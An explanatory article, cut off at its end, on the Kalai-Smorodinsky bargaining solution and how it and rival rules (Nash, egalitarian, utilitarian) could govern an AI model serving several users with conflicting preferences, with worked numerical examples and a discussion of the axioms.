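# Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining and the alignment of one AI system with several users

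## Why several users of one AI system need a rule for compromise

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is a rule from bargaining theory, the branch of economics that studies how people should share the gains from an agreement. It gives every party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed it in 1975. The rule is relevant to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because one AI system often has to act for several people who want different things.

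Four friends might ask an AI assistant in a shared chat to plan a week away. One wants to hike, one has little money, one refuses to get up early, and the assistant has to produce a single itinerary. *GroupTravelBench* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests how large language models, the text-generating systems behind chat assistants, handle this situation. Each of its 650 tasks puts one assistant into a simulated group chat with an average of about four travellers. Another language model plays the travellers, who hold private preferences of four strengths: must, prefer, avoid and reject. In 77.4% of the tasks, at least two travellers want incompatible things. The assistant can ask somebody to give way, or split the group for part of the trip and take a points penalty.

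Each traveller gains points for the preferences a finished plan satisfies and loses points for those it violates. Cheng and colleagues report two numbers: the group's average points, and the worst-off traveller's points as a percentage of the best-off traveller's. None of the nine models they tested exceeded 55% on the second. At most 12% of any model's plans passed the basic checks on transport, lodging, timing and cost, so some of the unfairness may just be bad planning, and newer models may do better.

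Better planning would still leave open which valid plan to choose. Suppose one plan gives two travellers 12 and 4 points, and another gives them 7 and 6. The first has the higher average (8 against 6.5), but the second is far more even (86 against 33). A benchmark can report both measures, but an assistant has to book one plan, so it needs a rule for trading one traveller's points against another's.

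### What personalisation leaves open

The obvious alternative to finding one answer for everyone is to fit the system to each user. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this approach, called personalised alignment, works. Asked about gene editing, a personalised assistant would give a bioethicist trial data and a discussion of uncertainty, and a layperson a simple analogy. Developers can put a description of the user into the prompt, encode the user's history as a vector that steers the model, or train a small add-on module with under 1% of the model's parameters. They could also keep a complete copy of the model for every user, but that is too expensive.

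This probably removes most of the conflict when only one person reads the answer and nobody else bears the consequences. Conflict remains in four kinds of situation.

- The users share an output. A trip has one itinerary and a living room has one temperature, however well the assistant knows everybody in it. A forum with a single front page needs one decision on whether a post stays up.
- The users share a budget. Money that the assistant spends on one friend's hotel room can't pay for another friend's dinners, and the same goes for computing time on a shared account.
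- The users share one set of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Small add-on modules leave the underlying model as it was, so somebody still has to choose its default behaviour and the limits that apply to everyone.
- One user's requests affect other people. An assistant that negotiates on behalf of its user, or searches a mailbox full of other people's messages, changes things for people who never asked it for anything.

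*When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that were designed for one user but ended up involving more people. Examples include smart-home assistants whose household members set different temperatures, group planners, fine-tuned models shared across departments, and note-takers that record everyone in a meeting. Much of what went wrong in these studies was unrelated to compromise. In one case, a shared cache failed to distinguish two people running the same application in separate sessions, a problem that calls for better engineering. But household members would still disagree about the temperature even if the engineering were perfect.

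Rank settles some of the remaining conflicts. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave models conflicting instructions from people of different authority, for example a chief executive who halts a project and an engineer who wants to carry on. Nearly all the models followed instructions less accurately when the users disagreed. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol from 94% to 87%. These tests have a right answer because the benchmark fixes the order of authority in advance. In the paper's general formula, the assistant maximises a weighted sum of what the users get, using weights set from outside. Yang and colleagues leave to future work how to weigh users when no order of authority is given.

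When four friends on holiday share an AI system, none of them has the authority to settle a disagreement. Yang and colleagues point out that training on one user at a time gives a model no rule for this case. They suspect that models may then side with whoever words a request most assertively or with whichever role appears most often. If so, the model would in effect be applying a poor rule to the friends' disagreement.

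### The rule inside preference training

Something similar happens earlier, when developers train a model on the judgments of many people. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, lay out the standard procedure. People see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, which is a function that gives every response a score r. The gap between two scores predicts how often people will choose the first response over the second:

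P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

Equal scores predict an even split, and a gap of 1 predicts that about 73% of people choose the higher-scoring response. The developers then train the language model to maximise the score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before this stage. If the penalty is weak, a small gap in scores can move a lot of probability from one response to another, so a small error in combining people's judgments can cause a large difference in behaviour.

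The procedure treats disagreement as noise around a shared standard of quality. When people want different things, the fitted score is a compromise between them. Halpern and colleagues show that in an idealised setting, with unlimited comparisons and a score that can be set separately for each response, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda score. This score, which comes from an 18th-century voting rule, is the probability that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative. The rankings match because, at the best fit, the model's average predicted win rate for each response equals that response's average win rate in the data, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate.

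Suppose 60 people rank response A over B over C, and 40 people rank B over C over A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, for an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. So B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to B. Many developers first reduce each comparison to its majority verdict and discard the rest as noise. A then beats both B and C and gets the highest score. This data-cleaning step changes the winner, but the people who ran it probably didn't think of it as choosing a voting rule.

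### The parts of a bargaining problem

Choosing such a rule deliberately requires writing the problem down. A simple version has just two of the friends, Ana and Ben, and four possible results.

| Plan | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mountains | 10 | 0 |
| Lake | 7 | 4 |
| City | 0 | 6 |
| No trip | 0 | 0 |

Utility is a number for how much a user values an outcome, scaled so that the user prefers gambles with higher average utility. Ana's 7 for the lake means she is indifferent between the lake for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the mountains and a 30% chance of staying home. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so if we double all her numbers and add 20, the resulting 40, 34 and 20 represent the same preferences.

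This causes trouble for the simplest rule, which is to choose the option with the largest total utility. With the numbers in the table, the lake wins with 11. If we multiply Ben's column by ten, his preferences stay the same, but the city now wins with 60 against 47 for the lake. Anyone who wants to add utilities has to explain where the common scale comes from.

A lottery selects one of several outcomes with stated probabilities. A coin toss between the mountains and the city is worth 5 to Ana and 3 to Ben, the average of each person's two numbers. People rarely want an AI system to choose their holiday by coin toss, but for a household that faces the same decision every evening, a lottery can mean taking turns.

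The feasible set contains every combination of utilities that some available plan or lottery can produce. On a graph with Ana's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical, it is a four-sided shape with the four plans at its corners and lotteries filling in everything between them. A result of 8 for Ana and 5 for Ben lies outside the set, so no rule can deliver it. Limits that nobody may bargain away belong in the definition of this set. Yang and colleagues, for instance, exclude any action that would reveal private information to someone without permission before they weigh anyone's interests.

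The fallback, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point, is what each user gets if they reach no agreement. For Ana and Ben, it is staying home, which is worth 0 to each. Suppose Ana's sister offers to take her hiking whatever happens, and the hike is worth 6 to Ana. Her fallback rises to 6, so the coin toss, worth 5, is now worse for her than no agreement, even though neither friend's tastes have changed. For an AI system, it's often unclear what "no agreement" would mean. The assistant might do nothing, carry on as before, or serve only one of the users.

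Finally, an outcome is Pareto efficient if no user can do better without another doing worse. The coin toss is not Pareto efficient, because the lake gives both friends more. Ordinary preference training can violate even this seemingly weak requirement. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem about reward models that compute a score as a weighted sum of fixed features. Such a model can score one response higher even when every person prefers the other. The same few weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, so the model can get a unanimous comparison wrong when other comparisons have more influence on the weights. The theorem does not establish how often this happens in practice.

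Pareto efficiency also doesn't narrow the choice much. The lake is efficient, but so are the mountains, where Ana gets everything she could hope for and Ben gets nothing.

### Social choice and bargaining

Two bodies of theory offer ways to narrow the choice further. Social choice theory studies how to turn individuals' differing preferences into a group decision. Its classic methods take each person's ranking of the options and produce a group ranking or a winner. The theory includes voting rules, such as Borda's, and Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which limits what any such method can achieve.

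Bargaining theory starts from the feasible set and the fallback, and picks one point. The example of Ana and Ben shows why the extra information is useful. Ana ranks the mountains first, the lake second and the city third, and Ben ranks them in the opposite order. If a first place earns two points and a second place one, all three trips tie at two points. The utilities break the tie because they show that the lake gives both friends most of what they want. If the lake were worth only 1 to each of them, their rankings would not change, but a coin toss between the mountains and the city would serve both of them better.

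The fallback also matters. The sister's offer doesn't change Ana's ranking of the three trips, so it wouldn't change the result of a vote. Under a bargaining rule, however, it guarantees Ana at least 6. Whether this is fair is one of the main disputes about using bargaining theory for this purpose. This guarantee gives people a reason to take part, because it protects them from agreements that leave them worse off than no agreement. It also favours people who arrived with better alternatives, even if they got them unfairly.

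The bargaining rules discussed here describe what an impartial mediator should choose for the people involved. A separate line of research models offers, threats and bluffs to predict what self-interested people will agree to. The first approach is closer to the position of a shared assistant. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction in the alignment literature, between methods that optimise a welfare or bargaining objective and methods that treat users as players who may misreport their preferences to sway the result. The distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because a mediator has to learn people's utilities somehow and they may have reasons to lie.

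John Nash founded the mediator's version of bargaining theory in 1950 with "The Bargaining Problem". He listed a few conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and proved that the only rule meeting them all is to choose the feasible point that maximises the product of the users' gains over the fallback. In 1975 Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced one of his conditions and got a different rule, which would give Ana and Ben the same fraction of the most each could have gained.

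## How the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is computed

Most rules give much the same answer to Ana and Ben's holiday problem, because the lake suits both of them fairly well. A harder choice shows the differences between the rules better. Suppose they also let their assistant plan their Saturdays, and it can offer a long hike (A), a short walk followed by a film (B), or two films (C). If they can't agree, each stays at home.

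| Plan | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 4 |
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, dealt with two-person problems of this kind. Their solution takes four steps.

1. Write down the feasible set S, which contains every pair of utilities that a plan or a lottery over plans can produce.
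2. Write down the fallback d, here (0, 0).
3. Find each user's best case, aᵢ. This is the most that user i could get while nobody else falls below the fallback. Ana's best case is 10, from plan A, and Ben's is 4, from plan C. Together they form the ideal point a = (10, 4).
4. Find the largest number t for which the point d + t(a − d) lies in S. That point is the KS solution.

The number t is the relative gain. At t = 0 both users have only their fallback, and at t = 1 both have their best case. Every value in between gives them the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

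(u₁ − d₁) / (a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂) / (a₂ − d₂) = t

On a graph with Ana's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical, S is a four-sided shape with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (6, 3) and (0, 4). The ideal point (10, 4) lies outside S, since no plan gives both users their best case. The solution is the point where a straight line from the fallback towards the ideal point leaves S. The line leaves through the edge that joins B and A, so the solution is a mixture of those two plans.

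A lottery that selects A with probability p, and B otherwise, is worth 6 + 4p to Ana and 3 − 3p to Ben. Dividing by the best cases and setting the results equal gives

(6 + 4p) / 10 = (3 − 3p) / 4

and therefore p = 3/23, or about 13%. The KS solution is 87% B and 13% A. It is worth 6.52 to Ana and 2.61 to Ben, and each has a relative gain of 0.652.

Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, mention that the rule can also be read as minimising each player's relative concession, the share of their largest possible gain that they give up. Here both friends concede about 35%, and no available lottery lets both concede less.

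With two users, t is never below one half, because the assistant could always toss a coin between Ana's best case and Ben's. Each would then get their own best case half the time and at least the fallback otherwise. In this example, the coin toss gives (5, 2), which lies on the line at t = 0.5, and plan B makes a higher t possible.

The condition in step 3 that nobody falls below the fallback makes no difference here, but it often does. If Ben had a standing invitation worth 2 to him, plan A would leave him worse off than no agreement, so its value of 10 to Ana would no longer count as her best case. Her best case would be 7.33, from a mixture of A and B worth exactly 2 to Ben. Some versions of the rule drop this condition, which can change the answer.

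### What the lotteries are for

None of the three plans lies on the line from the fallback to the ideal point, so without lotteries the assistant could equalise the relative gains only by leaving both friends at home. A lottery's utilities are weighted averages of its outcomes' utilities, so if people can agree to any lottery, the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

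Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains the two assumptions behind this with the example of a couple who can't decide between the park and the movies. The couple must be able to let a coin toss (or the Sunday weather) decide, and each partner must value the coin toss at the average of their values for the two outings. The second assumption holds for utilities by definition, but it can easily fail for other numbers, such as ratings out of ten.

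If the friends take turns instead of drawing lots, they go on the long hike on 3 of every 23 Saturdays and follow plan B on the other 20. But their relative gains are equal only on average. On any one Saturday, either Ana gets 60% and Ben gets 75%, or Ana gets 100% and Ben gets nothing. If the assistant were planning a single Saturday, it would run a 13% risk of a day that is worthless to Ben in order to close the gap between 60% and 75%. Ben's utilities already account for his dislike of the risk, but not for whether he and Ana would think the result fair after the draw. Many pairs of friends would probably prefer plan B.

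A version of the rule for cases without lotteries does choose plan B. Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, apply bargaining to engineering design, where the "players" are competing design goals and a lottery between two designs makes little sense. For each efficient option, they find the smallest relative gain any player receives, then choose the option where that gain is largest. For Ana and Ben, the smallest relative gain is 0.6 under B and 0 under both A and C.

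With two users and a convex set, this "largest minimum" is the KS solution, as *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) shows for a problem in machine learning. At the KS solution both relative gains are equal and the outcome is Pareto efficient, so raising one would lower the other, and with it the minimum. The largest-minimum form is also easier to compute.

### Three other rules on the same plans

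The Nash solution maximises the product of the users' gains over the fallback, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). On the graph, it is the point that forms the largest rectangle with the fallback at the opposite corner. Plan B has a product of 6 × 3 = 18, while A and C both have a product of 0. No lottery has a higher product than B. Moving from B towards A gives Ana 4 units for every 3 that Ben loses, but 4 is 67% of what Ana has at B, while 3 is all of what Ben has. Moving from B towards C gives Ben 1 unit for every 6 that Ana loses, and 6 is all of what she has at B. The Nash solution depends on how large changes are relative to what each user already has at the chosen point, whereas the KS solution depends on how large gains are relative to what each could have had in the best case.

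The egalitarian solution maximises the smallest absolute gain over the fallback. It dates to Kalai's *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* (1977). Its line on the graph rises from the fallback at 45 degrees, whatever the ideal point is, and leaves the feasible set between B and C. The result is a mixture of 57% B and 43% C, worth 3.43 to each user. Equal gains in utility leave Ben close to his best case and Ana far from hers.

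The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the users' utilities. The totals are 10 for A, 9 for B and 4 for C, so it selects the long hike every week. The rule ignores the fallback, so, as Kıbrıs points out, it can leave someone worse off than they would be with no agreement unless a separate condition prevents this. Ben is no worse off here only because his fallback is also worth 0.

Now multiply Ben's utilities by ten, to 0, 30 and 40, which leaves his preferences unchanged.

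| Rule | Choice | Utilities (Ana, Ben) | Relative gains (Ana, Ben) | Choice after multiplying Ben's numbers by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 87% B, 13% A | 6.52, 2.61 | 65%, 65% | 87% B, 13% A |
| Nash | B | 6, 3 | 60%, 75% | B |
| Egalitarian | 57% B, 43% C | 3.43, 3.43 | 34%, 86% | 71% A, 29% B |
| Utilitarian | A | 10, 0 | 100%, 0% | C |

Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten doesn't change the KS solution, because his gain and his best possible gain both grow tenfold, so their ratio stays the same. It doesn't change the Nash solution either, because every product of the users' gains grows tenfold and the same outcome still has the largest product.

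The change of units moves the other two solutions in opposite directions. The utilitarian totals are now 10, 36 and 40, so Ben gets two films every Saturday and Ana gets nothing. The egalitarian solution shifts towards Ana, because Ben now appears to gain much more from plan B. Both now get 8.82, but Ben's 8.82 is worth only 0.88 on his old scale, about a quarter of the 3.43 he had before.

This counts against the egalitarian and utilitarian rules only if the units are arbitrary. Kıbrıs notes that the egalitarian solution treats the parties' payoffs as comparable. If both friends' numbers measured the same thing on the same scale, say hours of pain avoided, a tenfold difference would be real, and it would be odd for a rule not to take it into account. The KS and Nash solutions don't use that information even when it is available.

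Multiplying a user's numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the KS solution. Binois and colleagues note that nonlinear rescaling, such as taking logarithms, can move it along the frontier. The assistant therefore needs to know how much Ana prefers A to B compared with how much she prefers B to staying at home, which a ranking of the plans doesn't show.

### How far apart the answers can be

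On the Saturday plans, the KS and Nash solutions are close. They are 0.11 apart when Ana and Ben's utilities are measured as relative gains, with the fallback at 0 and each person's best case at 1. In *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, Steinerberger (2026) uses the same scale to find the largest distance between two rules across all convex feasible sets for two parties. For KS and Nash, that distance is 0.372.

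In the extreme case, one plan gives Ana her best case and Ben nothing, and another gives Ben his best case and Ana half of hers. The Nash solution is the second plan, with relative gains of 0.5 for Ana and 1 for Ben. The KS solution mixes the two plans so that both users get 2/3. Ben gives up a third of his best case so that Ana gains a sixth of hers. Steinerberger comments that the KS solution ignores Ben's strong position in such a problem and that the Nash solution perhaps makes too much of it.

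Even after this scaling removes the problem with units, the utilitarian rule can differ much more from the KS solution, by up to 0.707. Suppose Ana's favourite plan gives Ben 1% of his best case, and Ben's favourite gives Ana nothing. The scaled totals are 1.01 and 1, so the utilitarian rule selects Ana's favourite, while the KS solution gives each of them about half of their best case. A 1% difference decides the outcome under the utilitarian rule, which is worrying when an assistant can only roughly estimate its users' preferences. Such extremes needn't be common, though. With the Saturday plans on the same scale, the totals are 1 for A, 1.35 for B and 1 for C, so the utilitarian rule would select B, as the Nash solution does.

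### Raiffa's earlier procedures

The idea of moving towards the ideal point predates 1975. Howard Raiffa discussed several "arbitration schemes" in work from 1951 and 1953, and Kıbrıs cites him alongside Kalai and Smorodinsky as a source of the rule. Trockel (2009), in *An Axiomatization of the Sequential Raiffa Solution*, counts essentially four solutions in that work: the Nash solution, two procedures that move towards agreement gradually, and a close relative of the KS solution. The last takes each party's best case from the whole feasible set, even if that outcome leaves the other party below its fallback. This makes no difference in the problem Raiffa drew, so his figure shows the KS solution.

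One of the gradual procedures is easy to confuse with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The parties start with a coin toss between their best cases and treat its expected value as a new fallback. They then work out new best cases from that fallback and repeat the process until nothing is left to gain. For Ana and Ben, the first coin toss gives (5, 2). From there, Ana could get at most 7.33 without pushing Ben below 2, and Ben could get at most 3.17 without pushing Ana below 5. The second toss gives (6.17, 2.58), and the third reaches the frontier at (6.36, 2.73).

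The KS solution is (6.52, 2.61), which is close to the gradual procedure's result but not the same. The gradual procedure keeps updating the best cases as the remaining options shrink, whereas Kalai and Smorodinsky fix them at the start. According to Trockel, Martin Shubik confused the two in a 1984 book. Shubik introduced the KS solution by its axioms but illustrated it with Raiffa's coin-toss procedure, which led to a different point.

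Raiffa's other gradual procedure replaces the coin tosses with infinitely small steps, each in proportion to what the parties could still gain. In Steinerberger's extreme case, it ends at about (0.6, 0.8), between the Nash solution at (0.5, 1) and the KS solution at (0.67, 0.67). Finding the endpoint requires solving a differential equation, usually numerically.

### Finding the solution by computer

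A ruler and a graph are enough to find the KS solution for three plans. For hundreds of plans, a computer can find it by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a weighted sum of unknowns when the constraints are also on weighted sums of those unknowns.

Let pₖ be the probability of plan k, and let uᵢ(k) be user i's utility for it. The first job is to find the best cases. For each user, the computer maximises that user's average utility over all lotteries that leave everyone else at or above the fallback. This is already a small linear programme. With the best cases in hand, one more programme gives the solution:

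- Maximise t.
- For every user i, the average utility Σₖ pₖuᵢ(k) must be at least dᵢ + t(aᵢ − dᵢ).
- The probabilities must be at least 0 and add up to 1.

For the Saturday plans, the two users' conditions are

10p_A + 6p_B ≥ 10t

3p_B + 4p_C ≥ 4t

The solution is p_A = 3/23, p_B = 20/23, p_C = 0 and t = 15/23, which is the 0.652 from before. No lottery can give both users a larger relative gain. Three times Ana's utility plus four times Ben's is 30 for plan A, 30 for plan B and 16 for plan C, so no lottery can bring this sum above 30. If both users have a relative gain of at least t, the sum is at least 3 × 10t + 4 × 4t = 46t, so t can be at most 30/46, or 15/23.

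The programme doesn't divide by aᵢ − dᵢ, so it can handle a user who has nothing to gain from any agreement. That user's relative gain would be zero divided by zero, but the programme only requires that the user doesn't fall below the fallback. With two users, a mixture of at most two plans is enough, however long the list of plans is, because the line from the fallback leaves the feasible set either at a corner or through an edge between two corners.

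Large linear programmes are relatively easy for a computer to solve. *On the allocation of multiple divisible assets to players with different utilities* (2014) cites a 1979 proof that the computing time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem, and adds that algorithms are faster in practice than the worst case suggests. Raiffa's coin-toss procedure takes longer because it needs new best cases in every round. The plans can also be more complex than days out. *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms* (2025) uses a linear programme to find the KS solution for two traders, where each plan is a complete set of rules for when they trade and at what price.

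The Nash solution needs a different method, because a product of gains isn't a weighted sum. *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) describes it as a maximisation over a convex set. An algorithm can approximate the solution as closely as desired if it can quickly test whether a point is feasible and find a boundary separating any infeasible point from the set. The Nash solution is therefore still practical to compute, though the KS solution is a little easier, at least when the options form a finite list.

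Many problems have no such list. A budget can be split in infinitely many ways, and the edge of the feasible set may then be a curve. Chen and Hooker define the KS solution as the point d + t(a − d) with the largest feasible t, which a computer can find by bisection. If one value of t is feasible, every smaller value is too, because the fallback is feasible and the set is convex. The computer can therefore test the middle of the range that contains the answer, discard the half that doesn't, and repeat.

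In an example from Kıbrıs with a curved edge, the European Union and a country that wants to join it bargain over a tariff rate r between 0 and 1. The Union's utility is 1 − r and the country's is √r. Both fallbacks are 0 and both best cases are 1. The Union therefore gets a relative gain of at least t if the tariff is at most 1 − t, and the country does if the tariff is at least t².

With two parties, the answer lies between 0.5 and 1, so the search starts at the midpoint, t = 0.75. There the country would need a tariff of at least 0.56 and the Union would accept at most 0.25, so 0.75 is too high. At 0.625, the country needs at least 0.391 and the Union accepts at most 0.375, so 0.625 is slightly too high. At 0.5625, the country needs at least 0.316 and the Union accepts at most 0.4375, so they can agree. The search converges to t = 0.618, with a tariff of 0.38. The Nash solution to the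 same problem is a tariff of one third, which is slightly better for the Union.

Twenty tests are enough to find t to within a millionth. The number of tests depends only on the precision required, but the amount of computation in each test depends on the available policies, because the computer has to find one that gives every user at least the required amount or establish that none exists.

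## The axioms behind the rule and the dispute with Nash

Equal relative gains is one of several ways of sharing that may look fair. Kalai and Smorodinsky defended it with a theorem. They listed four axioms, or conditions on how a rule should treat two people across all bargaining problems, and proved that only one rule meets them all. Anyone who rejects the rule must therefore reject at least one axiom. In practice, the dispute is almost entirely about the fourth axiom, because the other three also appear in Nash's 1950 theorem.

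### Four axioms and one rule

- Pareto efficiency: the rule always chooses a Pareto-efficient outcome.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two users' utilities leaves the feasible set and the fallback unchanged, both users get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero point of one user's utilities doesn't change the chosen outcome.
- Individual monotonicity: if the feasible set grows while Ana's best case stays the same, Ben doesn't end up with less. The same holds with the names swapped.

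The KS solution clearly meets the first three axioms. To see that it meets the fourth, suppose new plans appear and Ana's best case doesn't change. Ben's best case can't fall, so the line from the fallback to the ideal point either stays where it is or tilts towards him. If Ben now got less than before, Ana would get less too. The old outcome, which is still feasible, would then be better for both, so the new one couldn't be efficient.

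The second half of the theorem is that no other rule meets all four axioms. Kıbrıs gives a short proof, which runs as follows for the Saturday plans.

1. Rescale the utilities so that the fallback is (0, 0) and both best cases are 1, which scale invariance permits. The long hike (A) becomes (1, 0), the walk and film (B) becomes (0.6, 0.75), and the two films (C) become (0, 1). The KS solution is (0.652, 0.652).
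2. Consider a smaller feasible set with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.652, 0.652) and (0, 1). This set is symmetric, so the rule must give both friends the same utility. By efficiency, that utility is 0.652.
3. Return to the full set. It contains the smaller one, and both best cases are still 1. Monotonicity, applied once to each friend, implies that neither now gets less than 0.652.
4. In the full set, nobody can get more than 0.652 unless the other gets less. The rule must therefore choose (0.652, 0.652).

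These steps work for any two-person problem where somebody can always be given less than they could have had. The theorem fails with three or more people. Step 3 compares only sets in which each person's best case is the same. Kıbrıs credits Alvin Roth with noticing in 1979 that the theorem therefore needs only a weaker axiom, which doesn't apply when someone's best case changes.

### Nash's fourth axiom

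In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash also assumed efficiency and symmetry, and he built scale invariance into his definition of utility. His remaining axiom says that if the feasible set shrinks but still contains the chosen outcome, the rule must choose that outcome again. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, a name Arrow gave to a different condition on voting rules.

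Nash defended the axiom by imagining two rational people who agree that some outcome would be a fair bargain. He argued that they should also be willing to make a less restrictive agreement to ignore some of the other outcomes. That would leave them with the smaller problem, so the bargain that was fair in the larger problem should be fair in the smaller one.

Nash's proof starts from a symmetric set that contains the real one and removes options, whereas the Kalai-Smorodinsky proof above starts from a symmetric set inside the real one and adds them. For the Saturday plans, dividing Ana's utilities by 6 and Ben's by 3 turns plan B, the Nash solution, into (1, 1). The three plans' totals are then 1.67, 2 and 1.33, so they all fit inside the triangle containing every pair of utilities with a total of at most 2. The triangle is symmetric, so an efficient rule must choose (1, 1) there. Plan B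 is still available after removing the options the friends don't actually have, so independence requires the rule to choose it.

The KS solution violates independence. Suppose the cinema stops showing double bills, so plan C disappears. The friends' agreed mixture was 87% B and 13% A, so they weren't using plan C. But removing it lowers Ben's best case from 4 to 3, which changes the KS solution to 71% B and 29% A. Ben's utility drops from 2.61 to 2.14, and Ana's rises from 6.52 to 7.14. The Nash solution is plan B with or without plan C.

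| Axiom | KS | Nash | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | yes | yes | weak form | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Scale invariance | yes | yes | no | no |
| Individual monotonicity | yes | no | yes | no |
| Independence | no | yes | yes | yes |

The egalitarian solution satisfies both of the disputed axioms, so they don't contradict each other directly. They conflict only for a rule that is also efficient, symmetric and indifferent to units. Someone who is willing to compare Ana's utilities with Ben's can have both. (The "weak form" of efficiency means only that no other outcome is better for both users.)

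### A better menu and a smaller share

The standard objection to the Nash solution is that it violates monotonicity. In an example where utilities are again measured as relative gains, the friends have three plans: Ana's favourite at (1, 0), Ben's favourite at (0, 1) and a compromise at (0.75, 0.75). The problem is symmetric, so both rules choose the compromise.

Now somebody finds a fourth plan, worth 1 to Ana and 0.7 to Ben, and the old plans are all still available. Whatever utility Ana insists on, Ben can get at least as much as before. For example, if she insists on 0.75, he can get 0.775 from a lottery between the new plan and his favourite.

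The Nash solution is now the new plan, because its product of 0.7 is higher than the compromise's 0.5625. Ben's utility therefore falls from 0.75 to 0.70, although his options have only improved. The KS solution is a lottery with a 77% chance of the new plan and a 23% chance of Ben's favourite, which raises both friends to 0.769.

*Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (Kapeller and Steinerberger, 2017) gives a milder example, in which enlarging the feasible set moves the Nash solution from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65) but leaves the KS solution at (0.7, 0.7).

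A defender of Nash might say that these examples don't settle the matter, because Ben loses 0.05 so that Ana can gain 0.25. On this scale the Nash solution has a total of 1.7, against 1.54 for the KS solution, though Ben gets less under Nash. More generally, Rachmilevitch (2015) notes in *Egalitarian–utilitarian bounds in Nash's bargaining problem* that the Nash solution for two people always lies between the KS solution and the outcome with the largest total of relative gains.

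The Nash solution also faces a practical objection. If the friends' assistant uses it, Ben is better off when nobody tells the assistant about the new plan. If a rule gives people reasons to hide good ideas, the assistant will probably have fewer of them to choose from.

The KS solution only partly avoids this problem, because monotonicity protects Ben only while Ana's best case stays the same. With the original Saturday utilities, adding an all-day hike worth 20 to Ana and nothing to Ben doubles Ana's best case. Ben's utility then falls from 2.61 to 2.07 under the KS solution and from 3 to 2.14 under the Nash solution, so under either rule he would prefer that nobody mention the hike. Only the egalitarian solution leaves his utility unchanged, at 3.43. It satisfies a stronger axiom, which Kıbrıs describes, that no expansion of the feasible set may hurt anyone.

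### Bargaining chips or clutter

The loss of the double bill is the clearest test of independence. One argument for the KS solution is that options nobody chooses can still be bargaining chips. Ben can offer to stop asking for two films if Ana stops asking for the long hike. Once the double bill is gone, he has nothing to offer, and it seems natural that he should get less.

Independence implies that a person could lose every option that strongly favours them and be no worse off, provided the agreed outcome remains available. Suppose Ana and Ben would split a cake evenly, and then someone forbids Ana to take more than half. The Nash solution is still an even split, but the KS solution gives Ana a third and Ben two thirds, so that each gets two thirds of the most they could have had.

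Whether that is fair seems to depend on the reason for Ana's limit, though the KS solution is the same either way. If she can't eat more than half a cake, then a third of the cake is still most of what she can eat. If her plate is just small, it's hard to see why she should get less cake for that reason.

The best argument for Nash's independence axiom is that it makes the result more robust to variation in how someone defines the problem, even if the axiom seems odd once the options are fixed. Somebody has to decide which options count, and the decision is often arbitrary. An assistant that lists plans for a Saturday could easily leave out the double bill because nobody was likely to choose it. The omission lowers Ben's utility by 0.47 units under the KS solution but makes no difference under the Nash solution.

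One possible reply is to give up independence and make sure that an unbiased process draws up the options. The parties might, for example, bargain beforehand about what belongs on the list, but they would then need a rule for that bargain too. A more modest reply is that most omissions don't matter under the KS solution either. An unchosen plan affects the result only if it changes a user's best case, so the people who draw up the list can concentrate on finding each user's best plan.

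According to Kapeller and Steinerberger, critics have attacked independence since at least 1957, when Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa discussed it in a book. Kapeller and Steinerberger also quote the economist William Thomson's view that economists probably adopted the Nash solution because it was easy to calculate rather than for its axioms. That may help explain the Nash solution's popularity, but it isn't evidence that the independence axiom is wrong.

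Kapeller and Steinerberger's argument for the KS solution starts with a divorcing couple who agree to divide their property by some rule. Before they do, either of them can ask a court to decide who owns a disputed vase. The court decides at random, which shifts the fallback slightly in a random direction. They argue that a good rule should give neither person a reason to keep going to court.

In their example, the Nash solution is (1, 0.5) and the KS solution is (0.733, 0.633). If the court moves the fallback by a small distance ε, the second person gains about 0.17ε on average under the Nash solution, but only 0.057ε² under the KS solution. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.0017 against 0.000006. Both rules therefore create an incentive to go to court, but it is far larger under the Nash solution. Kapeller and Steinerberger also calculate the outcome at which neither person would gain by going to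 court. They report that the KS solution seems always to be at least as good for both people as that outcome, but they don't claim a general proof.

### Why cautious people get less

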